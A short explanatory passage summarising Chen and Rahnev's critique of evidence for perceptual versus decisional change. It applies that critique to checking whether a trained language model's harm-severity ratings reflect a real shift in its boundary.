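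The other sign comes from a model in which people gather evidence over time until they reach a decision. A change in perception was supposed to bias the rate at which evidence builds up, while a change in decision-making was supposed to shift only the starting point. The cues affected both the rate and the starting point. Chen and Rahnev conclude that neither sign establishes a perceptual change on its own. They think a perceptual change would certainly shift confidence, so the absence of such a shift is still evidence against a perceptual change.

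They recommend testing any proposed sign of a perceptual change on a task where such a change is impossible. A developer could run a similar check before treating lower severity ratings as a sign that a model's boundary has moved. The developer would instruct the original model to answer requests even when it considers them harmful, which gives it no reason to reclassify anything, and then ask for the ratings again. If the ratings fell as much as they did after training, the drop after training would not be good evidence that the boundary had moved.
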